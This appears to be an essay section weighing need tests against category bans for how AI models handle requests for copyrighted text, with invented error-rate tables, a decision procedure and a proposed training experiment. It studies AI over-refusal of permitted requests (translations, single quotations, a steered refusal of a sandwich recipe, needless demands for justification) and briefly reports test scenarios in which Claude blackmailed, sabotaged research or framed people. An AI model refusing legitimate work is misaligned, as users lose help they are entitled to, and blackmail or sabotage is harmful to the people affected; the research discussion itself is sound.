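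Premise 3 therefore has to survive some harder cases than parody.

Homage sometimes needs more of the original than mockery does. For a director who restages a scene from a film she loves, praising the film in an interview is a weak substitute. To honour it on screen, she needs something recognisable from it, though not a shot-by-shot copy. Gordon describes a case that required more copying, in which a splinter church wanted to distribute its founder's writings in their original form. The main church owned the copyright, disapproved of the original text and had issued only a revised edition. Believers who regarded the original as scripture needed every word. A federal appeals court ruled against the splinter church in 2000. A need test with a check for lost sales would probably have favoured it, since the owner wasn't selling the version its members wanted. Tushnet (2004), in *Copy This Essay*,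 similarly argues that plain copying can serve free speech and that fair use neglects such copying.

A strict need test would forbid every photograph in a collage, because the artist could replace any one of them. But Gordon points out that much modern art comments on shared culture by using the particular images that others made popular. An artist making a collage about 1990s advertising needs advertisements that viewers remember, so photographs of invented products won't work. The artist can choose any such advertisements, because the definition of need already allows for interchangeable sources. Free photographs are enough for a collage that is only meant to look nice.

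**Satire** is the hardest of the three for premise 3. The court was right that "All She Wants to Do Is Tax" could have used another tune. But the original song, about people who dance while the world falls apart, suited DeVore's joke better than "Yankee Doodle" would have. Green adds that satirists often imitate a familiar form so closely that the audience is fooled at first. In his own test for satire, necessity is only one of five factors, which also include injury to the owner and the value of the satire.

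The best fix is to judge a substitute by its force as well as its content. The US Supreme Court made a similar point in *Cohen v. California* (1971), about a man who displayed a crude slogan against the draft. He could have expressed the same idea politely, but the Court recognised that people often choose words for their emotional effect. By this standard, a satirist reasonably needs a particular song if the joke depends on it, but not if they chose it because it was in the charts.

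Premise 3 is false if read strictly, because it rules out too much good work. A weaker version that requires only reasonable need is still defensible. Need is reasonable when every adequate substitute would be clearly worse, counting emotional and artistic effect. This version handles homage and collage fairly well, but it still excludes some harmless satire unless the policy also allows uses that do the author almost no harm.

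### Purposes nobody can check

Premise 4 has some obvious support. A model can read the whole conversation and suggest a public-domain poem in a second. But it can't check whether a user who mentions an essay is really writing one, and users face no penalty for lying to it.

The library in *CCH* had the same problem, because its staff copied cases, statutes and extracts from legal texts without knowing exactly what each lawyer would do with them. The court still let the library rely on its patrons' purposes, as Drassinower notes. That was reasonable partly because nearly everyone who asks a law library for judgments is doing legal research. York University's *Towards a normative basis for user rights in copyright* asks whether the court would have been as generous to a music library whose patrons wanted recordings for private study. It probably would not have been, and a general chatbot is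 more like the music library than the law library.

Gordon raised a related objection at the roundtable, that a rule that follows the deep purposes of copyright in every case would be expensive and hard to predict. She thought that most people, choosing without knowing their own position, would accept a cheaper rule that fits some cases badly. Category bans and word limits are rules of this kind.

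How much accuracy a need test buys depends largely on how many users are telling the truth. Suppose 1,000 users each ask for a passage of protected text and state a purpose that, if true, would need it. In 800 cases the purpose is true, and in 200 it is false. A wrongful refusal turns away a true purpose, and a wrongful permission serves a false one. The following rates are invented:

- Under the need test, the model accepts 90% of the true purposes. It also accepts 75% of the false ones, catching only those where the story doesn't match the request.
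- The category ban refuses everyone.
- The amount cap allows any request for up to 25 words. That covers 60% of the true purposes but only 10% of the false ones, because people who lie to get lyrics usually want the whole song.

The table gives the results for this mix and for two others.

| True purposes among 1,000 | Need test | Category ban | Amount cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 80 wrongful refusals, 150 wrongful permissions | 800 refusals, 0 permissions | 320 refusals, 20 permissions |
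| 500 | 50 refusals, 375 permissions | 500 refusals, 0 permissions | 200 refusals, 50 permissions |
| 100 | 10 refusals, 675 permissions | 100 refusals, 0 permissions | 40 refusals, 90 permissions |

With 800 honest users, the need test makes 230 mistakes, the cap 340 and the ban 800. The cap makes the fewest mistakes with 500 honest users, and the ban makes the fewest with 100. At these rates, the need test makes the fewest mistakes when more than about 68% of stated purposes are true, the ban when fewer than about 14% are, and the cap in between.

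The need test's lead is also fragile. If a wrongful permission is twice as bad as a wrongful refusal, the cap wins with 800 honest users, scoring 360 points to the need test's 380 (lower is better). All of the cap's wrongful permissions are for 25 words or fewer, while many of the need test's are for whole songs. The share of honest users will also fall as more people learn that saying "it's for an essay" works, so a policy that was right at first may be wrong within months.

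A mixed policy does better. The model could give short extracts to anyone, and longer ones only where the conversation shows the need, for example because the user has pasted a draft that discusses the passage. Suppose 60% of the honest users with longer requests can show this, and 20% of the dishonest ones can fake it. With 800 honest users, the policy makes 128 wrongful refusals and 56 wrongful permissions, for a total of 184 mistakes. With 500 honest users, it makes 220 mistakes, still fewer than the cap's 250. With 100, it makes 268, and the ban remains the better choice.

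So premise 4 is true only in some settings. A poetry tutor that a school provides to its pupils could probably apply a need test. A public chatbot with no information about its users should rely less on what they say and more on what they are visibly doing.

### Users who give no reasons

Some people will object to any policy that asks users why they need protected material. A bookshop doesn't ask customers why they want a book, and an adult shouldn't have to explain herself to software in order to quote a poem. The reason may also be private, as it would be for someone choosing a reading for a funeral.

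The objection is a good one against a model that interrogates people, but a need test seldom requires that, because the need is usually clear from the task. Someone who asks why the last line of a poem breaks the metre needs that line. Someone who wants a parody of a song's chorus needs enough of the chorus for listeners to recognise it. A user who pastes a translation and disputes one sentence needs that sentence in both languages.

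Inferring a user's purpose works less well when the request gives no context, such as a request for the full lyrics of a song. The model can assume the most common purpose, reading or singing the words, and answer accordingly. Users who give no reason then get about the same treatment as under a category ban, so the need test leaves them no worse off. Those who want more can explain why they need it.

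One drawback of a need-based policy is that people who write fluent, detailed prompts will get more than people who don't, even when their needs are the same. A teenager with an essay due, for example, may not think to mention the assignment. Letting everyone have a short extract without giving a reason removes most of that unfairness, because most honest users want only a short extract.

### A decision procedure

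A company could turn the repaired argument into five questions for its model.

1. **Is the material protected?** If the output would contain only facts, ideas, a general style or public-domain work, help the user and stop here.
2. **What is the purpose?** Infer it from the task, and describe it without building in the copying. Ask the user only if the answer could change the outcome. If there are no clues, assume that the user wants to read, hear or look at the work.
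3. **Is there a substitute?** Look for something that takes less protected material, would serve nearly as well and is within this user's reach. If there is one, offer it. If the user turns it down, with or without a reason, consider only a short extract.
4. **How much is required?** Use no more than the purpose calls for, and use the exact words only if a paraphrase would lose something that matters. For a long passage, look for support in the conversation.
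5. **Would the output replace the original?** Consider what would happen if everyone who asked got the same answer. Count lost sales and licences of a kind that the owner really offers, but not a fee for permission to criticise. If the output would replace the original, shorten it or refuse.

The third question lets a user decline a substitute without having to justify their taste. For the condolence card, the model might suggest some lines by Christina Rossetti. If the user still prefers the living poet, the model supplies four lines, because they are short and don't replace the original. A request for a novel published last week fails the fifth question, however real the reader's need.

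The table compares the procedure with two simpler policies. The transformation test here is a check for new content, and the category ban covers all protected lyrics, verse and characters in any amount.

| Request | Five questions | Transformation test | Category ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full lyrics, no reason given | Refuse the full text, and offer a summary or a line or two | Refuse | Refuse |
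| One line by a living poet, for an essay | Quote it | Refuse | Refuse |
| Parody of a song | Write it, with enough of the original to be recognisable | Allow | New words only |
| Political satire set to the same song | Offer a free tune, and if the user keeps the song, echo it only briefly | Allow | New words only |
| Banner with a described character | Draw a different character | Allow | Draw a different character |
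| Story in a living novelist's manner | Write it | Allow | Write it |

The answer about the satire changes if the politician plays the song at every rally, because no other tune would then work nearly as well. The model could then borrow as much of the song as it would for the parody.

The procedure and the ban give the same result for the banner and the story, and nearly the same result for the lyrics. They differ mainly on the line of verse and the parody. A company that already has a ban could therefore get most of the procedure's benefit by adding two exceptions, one for short quotations and one for work that comments on its source. Both exceptions are easier to write and check than a need test.

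Those exceptions would miss people who need a lot of a work but aren't commenting on it, such as the splinter church and the artist who makes a collage of remembered advertisements. The satirist with the rally song would get only a line or two. Whether these users justify the extra difficulty depends on how common they are and how reliably a model could recognise them.

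## How a refusal policy generalises to new requests

Even if a company writes a careful policy on protected material, its model may follow a different rule. Developers usually teach a model when to refuse by training it on sample requests paired with the right responses. When users send other requests, the model's answers depend on how its training generalises, meaning how behaviour learned from the samples carries over to new requests.

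### Four training examples and four rules

Suppose a developer trains a model on these four items:

1. A user wants something to sing at a party and asks for the full lyrics of a recent hit, naming the songwriter. The model refuses.
2. A user wants something to copy out as handwriting practice and asks for every verse of a ballad by a named living songwriter. The model refuses.
3. A user asks for an email to a landlord about a broken boiler. The model writes it.
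4. A user asks how vaccines work. The model explains.

The developer meant these four items to teach a need test, but a rule against long quotations, a rule against requests that name an author, and a rule against anything that looks like lyrics would each give the right answer on all four too. Adding a thousand more items of the same kinds wouldn't help distinguish the need test from these other rules.

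Different items would help, as the next table shows.

| Request | No long quotations | No named authors | Nothing like lyrics | Nothing unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first chapter of *A Tale of Two Cities* by Charles Dickens | Refuse | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
| Ten pages of a recent novel, by title only, as filler text for a page layout | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Refuse |
| One line by a named living poet, for an essay about that line | Answer | Refuse | Refuse | Answer |
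| A new song about the user's cat | Answer | Answer | Refuse | Answer |

The Dickens chapter and the filler text are enough to distinguish the four rules, because each rule gives a different pair of answers. This works only if the developer has thought of every rule the model might learn, and the model could also have learned to refuse famous works or any request containing the word "full". A set of *n* yes-or-no items can distinguish at most 2ⁿ rules, and nobody can list all the candidates in advance.

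The model may not settle on a single rule. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a model trained to follow different policies depending on the language it reasoned in. Without intervention, it reasoned in Chinese on roughly 40% of prompts, so it switched between policies. A model trained on lyrics could similarly follow a length rule in one conversation and a lyrics rule in the next.

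### Copyright refusals in existing models

Three studies offer some evidence of what current training has taught models about copyright. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social and political subjects. Every two weeks, they gave each page's text to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot with the instruction "repeat after me". The refusal rate ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

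Some of the GPT models' refusals cited copyright. These refusals were mistakes, because Wikipedia's licences let anyone copy its text with attribution, and the user had supplied the text. A need test is unnecessary here because the rights holders have already given permission.

These mistakes are only part of a small total, so the study doesn't show that wrongful copyright refusals are common. A mention of copyright in a refusal also doesn't prove that copyright caused it. GPT-4.1 most often gave the length of the text as its reason for refusing. It gave length as one reason for refusing a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, yet it repeated longer pages more than 380 times. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the stated reasons as language that models have learned to use when refusing, which seems right.

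In *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested copyright refusals by showing 12 models images of text from 250 protected sources, including books, news articles, lyrics and software documentation. The prompts asked the models to repeat, paraphrase or translate the text, or to extract a single sentence. Several wordings of each prompt and five ways of showing or omitting a copyright notice brought the total to 50,000 combinations. The table gives refusal rates for four of the models when the image carried no notice.

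| Model | Repeat | Extract a sentence | Paraphrase | Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 53% | 8% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 2% | 6% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 | 22% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

Most of the 12 models hardly ever refused, so over-refusal was mainly a concern with GPT-4o. It refused about half the requests to quote a single sentence, which a rule against long quotations would allow. It also refused nearly all the translations but few of the paraphrases, although a transformation test based on new content would treat them alike because both replace the original words. GPT-4o seems to have learned to refuse according to the kind of task, in a way that matches none of the rules in this debate.

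Xu and colleagues count all four tasks as possible infringement, so they score a refusal as a success. Some of those successes look more like over-refusals, such as declining to translate a page the user supplied, a task OpenAI's policy probably allows. The prompts also gave no purpose for the task, so the results can't show whether need affects any model's response.

Some models refused more often when the text prompt included the work's own copyright notice. Average refusal rates rose from 62% to 73% for GPT-4o and from 7% to 28% for Claude 3.7. These models were partly reacting to the notice itself. A notice is reasonable evidence that somebody claims rights, but a recent novel is just as protected without one.

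Xu and colleagues also say that models fine-tuned for copyright awareness often can't tell whether a work is still protected, so they reject whatever they encounter. This would be the clearest example of bad generalisation in this area, but it comes from their discussion of earlier defences, not their main experiments. Their own defence looks up a work's copyright status online and warns the model when a request seems risky. It raised GPT-4o's average refusal rate from 62% to 77% and caused no refusals in 80 interactions about unprotected content. A lookup like this could also help a model apply a need test, which requires knowing whether the work is protected.

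### A refusal feature inside one model

The third study, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model to find internal features that only one of them had. A feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity that tends to occur with some topic or behaviour. Researchers can test what a feature does by steering, which means artificially strengthening or weakening it while the model writes.

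Researchers unexpectedly found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled copyright refusals. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. When they weakened it, the model stopped refusing requests for protected text but mostly made the text up. The feature therefore controls whether the model refuses, and has little to do with whether it has memorised the text. Refusal training doesn't necessarily remove memorised text either, and production models can still reproduce long passages of some books.

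The sandwich refusal suggests that this model has learned copyright refusal as a general category that it can apply to almost any request. Explaining how to make a sandwich doesn't require a protected source, and the method itself isn't protected. A model that checked whether the material was protected, what the use was for and whether substitutes existed would presumably be harder to push into this mistake with one adjustment.

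But this is weak evidence about ordinary use. Steering can push a feature far beyond its normal strength, and GPT-OSS-20B doesn't normally refuse sandwich recipes. Jiralerspong and Bricken also make no claim about where the features came from, so it's unclear whether deliberate refusal training produced this one. A model trained on a need test might also develop a similar feature, perhaps one that makes it ask users to justify themselves.

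### Training on refusals and training on reasons

None of these studies trained one model on a need test and another on a ban. The best evidence on how the form of training affects generalisation comes from research on dangerous requests, so applying it to copyright is extrapolation.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) studied why models refuse harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. They trained four small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. They kept the harmful requests the same but varied the responses, which contained a stock refusal, an explanation of what was wrong with the request, or both. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with harmful requests drawn from two standard test sets.

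| Training responses | Harmless lookalikes answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 48% | 3% and 2% |
| Refusal followed by a reason | 39% | 2% and 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason only, naming the specific request | 80% | 4% and 5% |

Training models on reasons helped them answer many more harmless questions, but only when the reasons didn't follow a stock refusal. Models trained on a refusal plus a reason refused more harmless questions than models trained on the refusal alone. The fixed opening seems to be partly responsible, because putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason cut the share of harmless questions answered from 71% to 44%. The models trained on reasons also answered slightly more harmful requests on one of the two test sets.

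In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal sentence only to the training responses for requests containing one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, down from 88%, and mostly behaved as before on questions about drugs, killing and stealing. However, it answered fewer questions about money, as did the models trained with each of the other words. A few dozen refusals were enough to make a model refuse more harmless requests containing the chosen word. If copyright training works the same way, a model that learns to say "I can't reproduce those lyrics" may also refuse more harmless requests that mention a song.

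Anthropic found that including reasons in training data had a similar advantage in a very different setting. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional scenarios in which Claude could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well only reduced this to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

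The researchers then got the same improvement from a much smaller and less similar set of conversations, in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. The quality of the advice mattered a lot, as the misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's principles. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining principles can work better than demonstrating good behaviour, and that doing both works best. The difference between 15% and 3% is hard to dismiss, although they were studying their own company's models and blackmail is very different from a request for song lyrics.

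*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) also found that plain refusal training generalises poorly to unfamiliar attacks, and that training models to reason from guidelines works better, though not always as well as the best existing methods. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes earlier work at OpenAI that trained models to reason over a whole written policy before answering, which reduced both successful attacks and unjustified refusals. A written policy gives a model more information than the four training items did, because it can state explicitly that the objection isn't to named authors.

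### Judging the output instead of the user

A need test depends on what the user is trying to achieve, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives reason to worry about this. OpenAI's earlier models learned to comply or refuse based on the intent they detected in a request. In the paper's example, two prompts ask for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material. OpenAI's o3 answered the prompt that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

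Their alternative scores the model's answer. During training, the answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, each between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s.

An unsafe answer receives no reward in training, however helpful it is. A safe answer receives more reward if it answers as much of the question as it can or suggests a good alternative. Yuan and colleagues tested this method by training two models that differed only in their safety training, one with this method and one with refusal training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the first model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the first model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

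A copyright version could lower *s* as an answer contained more protected material. The model would then learn to give a short extract or a good summary without investigating why the user wanted it. This resembles the amount cap more than the need test, and users would find it harder to get around by claiming to be writing an essay. But it would give too little to a critic who needs a long quotation, unless *s* counted only the material beyond what the purpose required. The score would then depend on the user's purpose, which is difficult to check.

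### Anthropic's case for explaining principles

Anthropic has adopted explained principles as its general approach. On 21 January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, a long document that describes how the model should behave and why. Fortune (2026) reported that the constitution replaced a simpler list of principles. Anthropic argues that a model must understand the reasons for its instructions to exercise good judgement in new situations, and that rigid rules can go wrong in unforeseen cases. In the constitution, it compares Claude to an experienced senior professional, whom people trust to use judgement without "rigid checklists".

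Anthropic concedes that rules can be more "predictable, transparent, and testable", and keeps a few absolute ones for especially dangerous behaviour, such as helping with biological weapons. Quoting song lyrics is not in that class, yet Claude Fable 5.1's prompt bans it in any amount. The constitution lets Anthropic add more specific guidelines, so the ban doesn't contradict it outright, but the ban is still the kind of rule that Anthropic says can work badly in unforeseen cases.

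Anthropic has found that when principles conflict and a policy doesn't specify how to resolve the conflict, models get mixed signals in training and resolve it in different ways. "Respect creators" and "be helpful" conflict in nearly every request for protected material. A need test provides a way to settle many of these conflicts, but vague words such as "adequate" can cause the same problem.

### How training spreads

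In Anthropic's experiment, training on advice conversations changed how Claude behaved when it was acting on its own with access to email, even though the conversations contained no blackmail scenarios or tool use. That change was welcome, but the effects of training can also spread in harmful ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken cite 2025 research on "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning on a narrow task made models misbehave much more broadly.

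Although neither finding involves copyright, they make it unsafe to assume that a policy about lyrics will affect only lyrics. A category ban teaches a model to decline, and a need test also teaches it to ask people why they want something. The habit of asking could spread to requests where the question makes no sense.

### What each policy would probably do

This evidence suggests three predictions, all extrapolations, about how a model trained on a need test would compare with one trained on a category ban.

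A model trained on a need test is likely to refuse fewer public-domain and analytical requests than one trained on a ban. To teach a need test, developers have to include pairs of examples, such as one where the model quotes a living poet's line for an essay and one where it refuses to supply the same line as filler text. With these pairs in the training data, verse alone doesn't predict refusal. Under a ban, nearly all the refused examples involve something that looks like verse or lyrics, so the model is more likely to also refuse to quote Keats, whose work is in the public domain. The advantage would shrink if developers using a ban added many examples of the model quoting Keats, which would take little effort.

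The model should learn to depend more on a request's stated purpose, because that purpose decides many of the training examples. But it may learn only the phrases that go with permission. If "for my essay" appears mostly in examples where the model gives a quotation, the model could treat the phrase itself as permission, even when a user asks for a whole song. In Kim and Kim's experiment, the word "shoot" became a warning sign in a similar way.

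**The model might demand unnecessary justification**, such as asking why a user wants a Shakespeare sonnet or a sandwich recipe. This is the least certain of the three, because no study has trained a model to ask about purpose in copyright cases and then tested whether it also does so elsewhere. Developers could reduce the risk by including many training examples in which the model answers without asking, and by varying the wording of its questions so that it doesn't learn a stock phrase.

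A category ban should generalise in nearly the opposite way to a necessity test. A model trained on the ban would respond almost the same way whether or not a user mentioned an essay, so it would be hard to manipulate but would not help a student who really was writing one. It would refuse more harmless material that resembles protected work, including old poems and perhaps the user's own songs. It might also miss protected material that does not resemble its training examples, such as ten pages of a novel requested as filler text. If the training affected other kinds of requests, the model would refuse them rather than ask questions.

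### An experiment to decide between them

Researchers could test these predictions by training several copies of the same base model on different copyright policies. Simply comparing a copy trained on a need test with one trained on a category ban would be hard to interpret, because need-test responses naturally include reasons, while a ban's responses can be bare refusals. If the need-test model did better, the reasons alone might explain the difference.

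The experiment should therefore teach each policy twice, once with decisions alone and once with reasons. Even a ban can have reasons, such as that songwriters earn money from lyrics sites but not from the model. Adding a transformation test as a third policy makes six versions, and a model with no copyright training makes seven. Training each version three times, with the examples in a different random order, would show how much of any difference is due to chance. These 21 training runs are feasible for small models if a few hundred refusals are enough, as they were for Kim and Kim.

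All versions should use the same number of training examples, with the same share ending in refusal. Otherwise a model might refuse more because it was trained on more refusals. The responses should also be similar in length and open in varied ways, given the effect of a fixed "Thank you for asking!" opening.

For the test, the researchers could commission new poems and songs in an old-fashioned style and paste them into the prompts. Half the prompts would give the work's date as 1890 and half as 2024. The model couldn't have memorised the works, and only the date would change, so any difference in its answers would have to come from the apparent copyright status. The researchers would score the answers as if the stated date were true.

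The test requests should vary protection, need and transformation separately, which gives eight combinations. Every request in the table below involves repeating at least some of the original words, and "refuse" includes offering an alternative. A policy "spreads" when the model also applies it to works that nobody owns.

| Work | Request | Need test | Need test that spreads | Category ban | Category ban that spreads |
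|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Parody mocking the song (needed, transformed) | Help | Help | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2024 | One line for an essay about it (needed, unaltered) | Help | Help | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2024 | Political satire, any tune would do (not needed, transformed) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2024 | Whole song as filler text (not needed, unaltered) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
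| 1890 | Parody mocking the song | Help | Help | Help | Refuse |
| 1890 | One line for an essay about it | Help | Help | Help | Refuse |
| 1890 | Political satire, any tune would do | Help | Refuse or ask why | Help | Refuse |
| 1890 | Whole song as filler text | Help | Refuse or ask why | Help | Refuse |

If a model helps with both the parody and the satire of the 2024 song but refuses the single line and the filler text, it has learned a transformation test, even if its developers meant to teach it a different one.

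Two differences summarise most of the table. Let N₂₀₂₄ be the share of needed requests the model helps with minus the share of unneeded requests it helps with, for works dated 2024. Let N₁₈₉₀ be the same difference for works dated 1890. A model that has learned the need test properly has N₂₀₂₄ = 1 and N₁₈₉₀ = 0. If the model also applies the test to old works, N₁₈₉₀ rises towards 1. Under a category ban, both differences are 0 whether or not the ban has spread to old works, so the researchers would also need the overall refusal rate for the 1890 works to detect the spread.

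The other measurements should include:

- **Purpose sensitivity.** How much more often the model helps when the same request comes with a stated purpose. The researchers should try purposes that fit the request and ones that don't, such as an essay about one line from someone who asks for the whole song.
- **Unprompted questions.** How often the model asks users to explain themselves when they want a recipe, a tax letter or some code.
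- **Protected words.** How many words of the original each answer repeats, and the longest unbroken run.
- **Usefulness.** How well the answer serves the stated purpose, according to human readers who don't know which model wrote it.

Researchers would have to repeat each request many times. When Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a page on anti-abortion movements that it had never refused before, it refused 75 times out of 100. One try per request would have missed this. Detecting rare problems would also require a wide range of requests. Researchers would need about 2,300 different harmless requests per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that asks needless questions 2% of the time from one that does so 1% of the time.

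Several results could count against a need test. If the ban with reasons refused no more of the 1890 works than the need test with reasons, the need test would lose its main predicted advantage over a ban. If adding "for my essay" to a request were enough to get whole songs, the policy would be too easy to abuse on a public chatbot. If the model often asked needless questions, that would be a reason to let it infer purposes without ever asking about them.

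Small models might not behave like the ones people use, which are much larger and run with system prompts and filters. A company would have to repeat the test on a production model before relying on the results. OpenAI has already trained a matched pair of models to compare two ways of handling dangerous requests, and could do the same for requests involving copyright.
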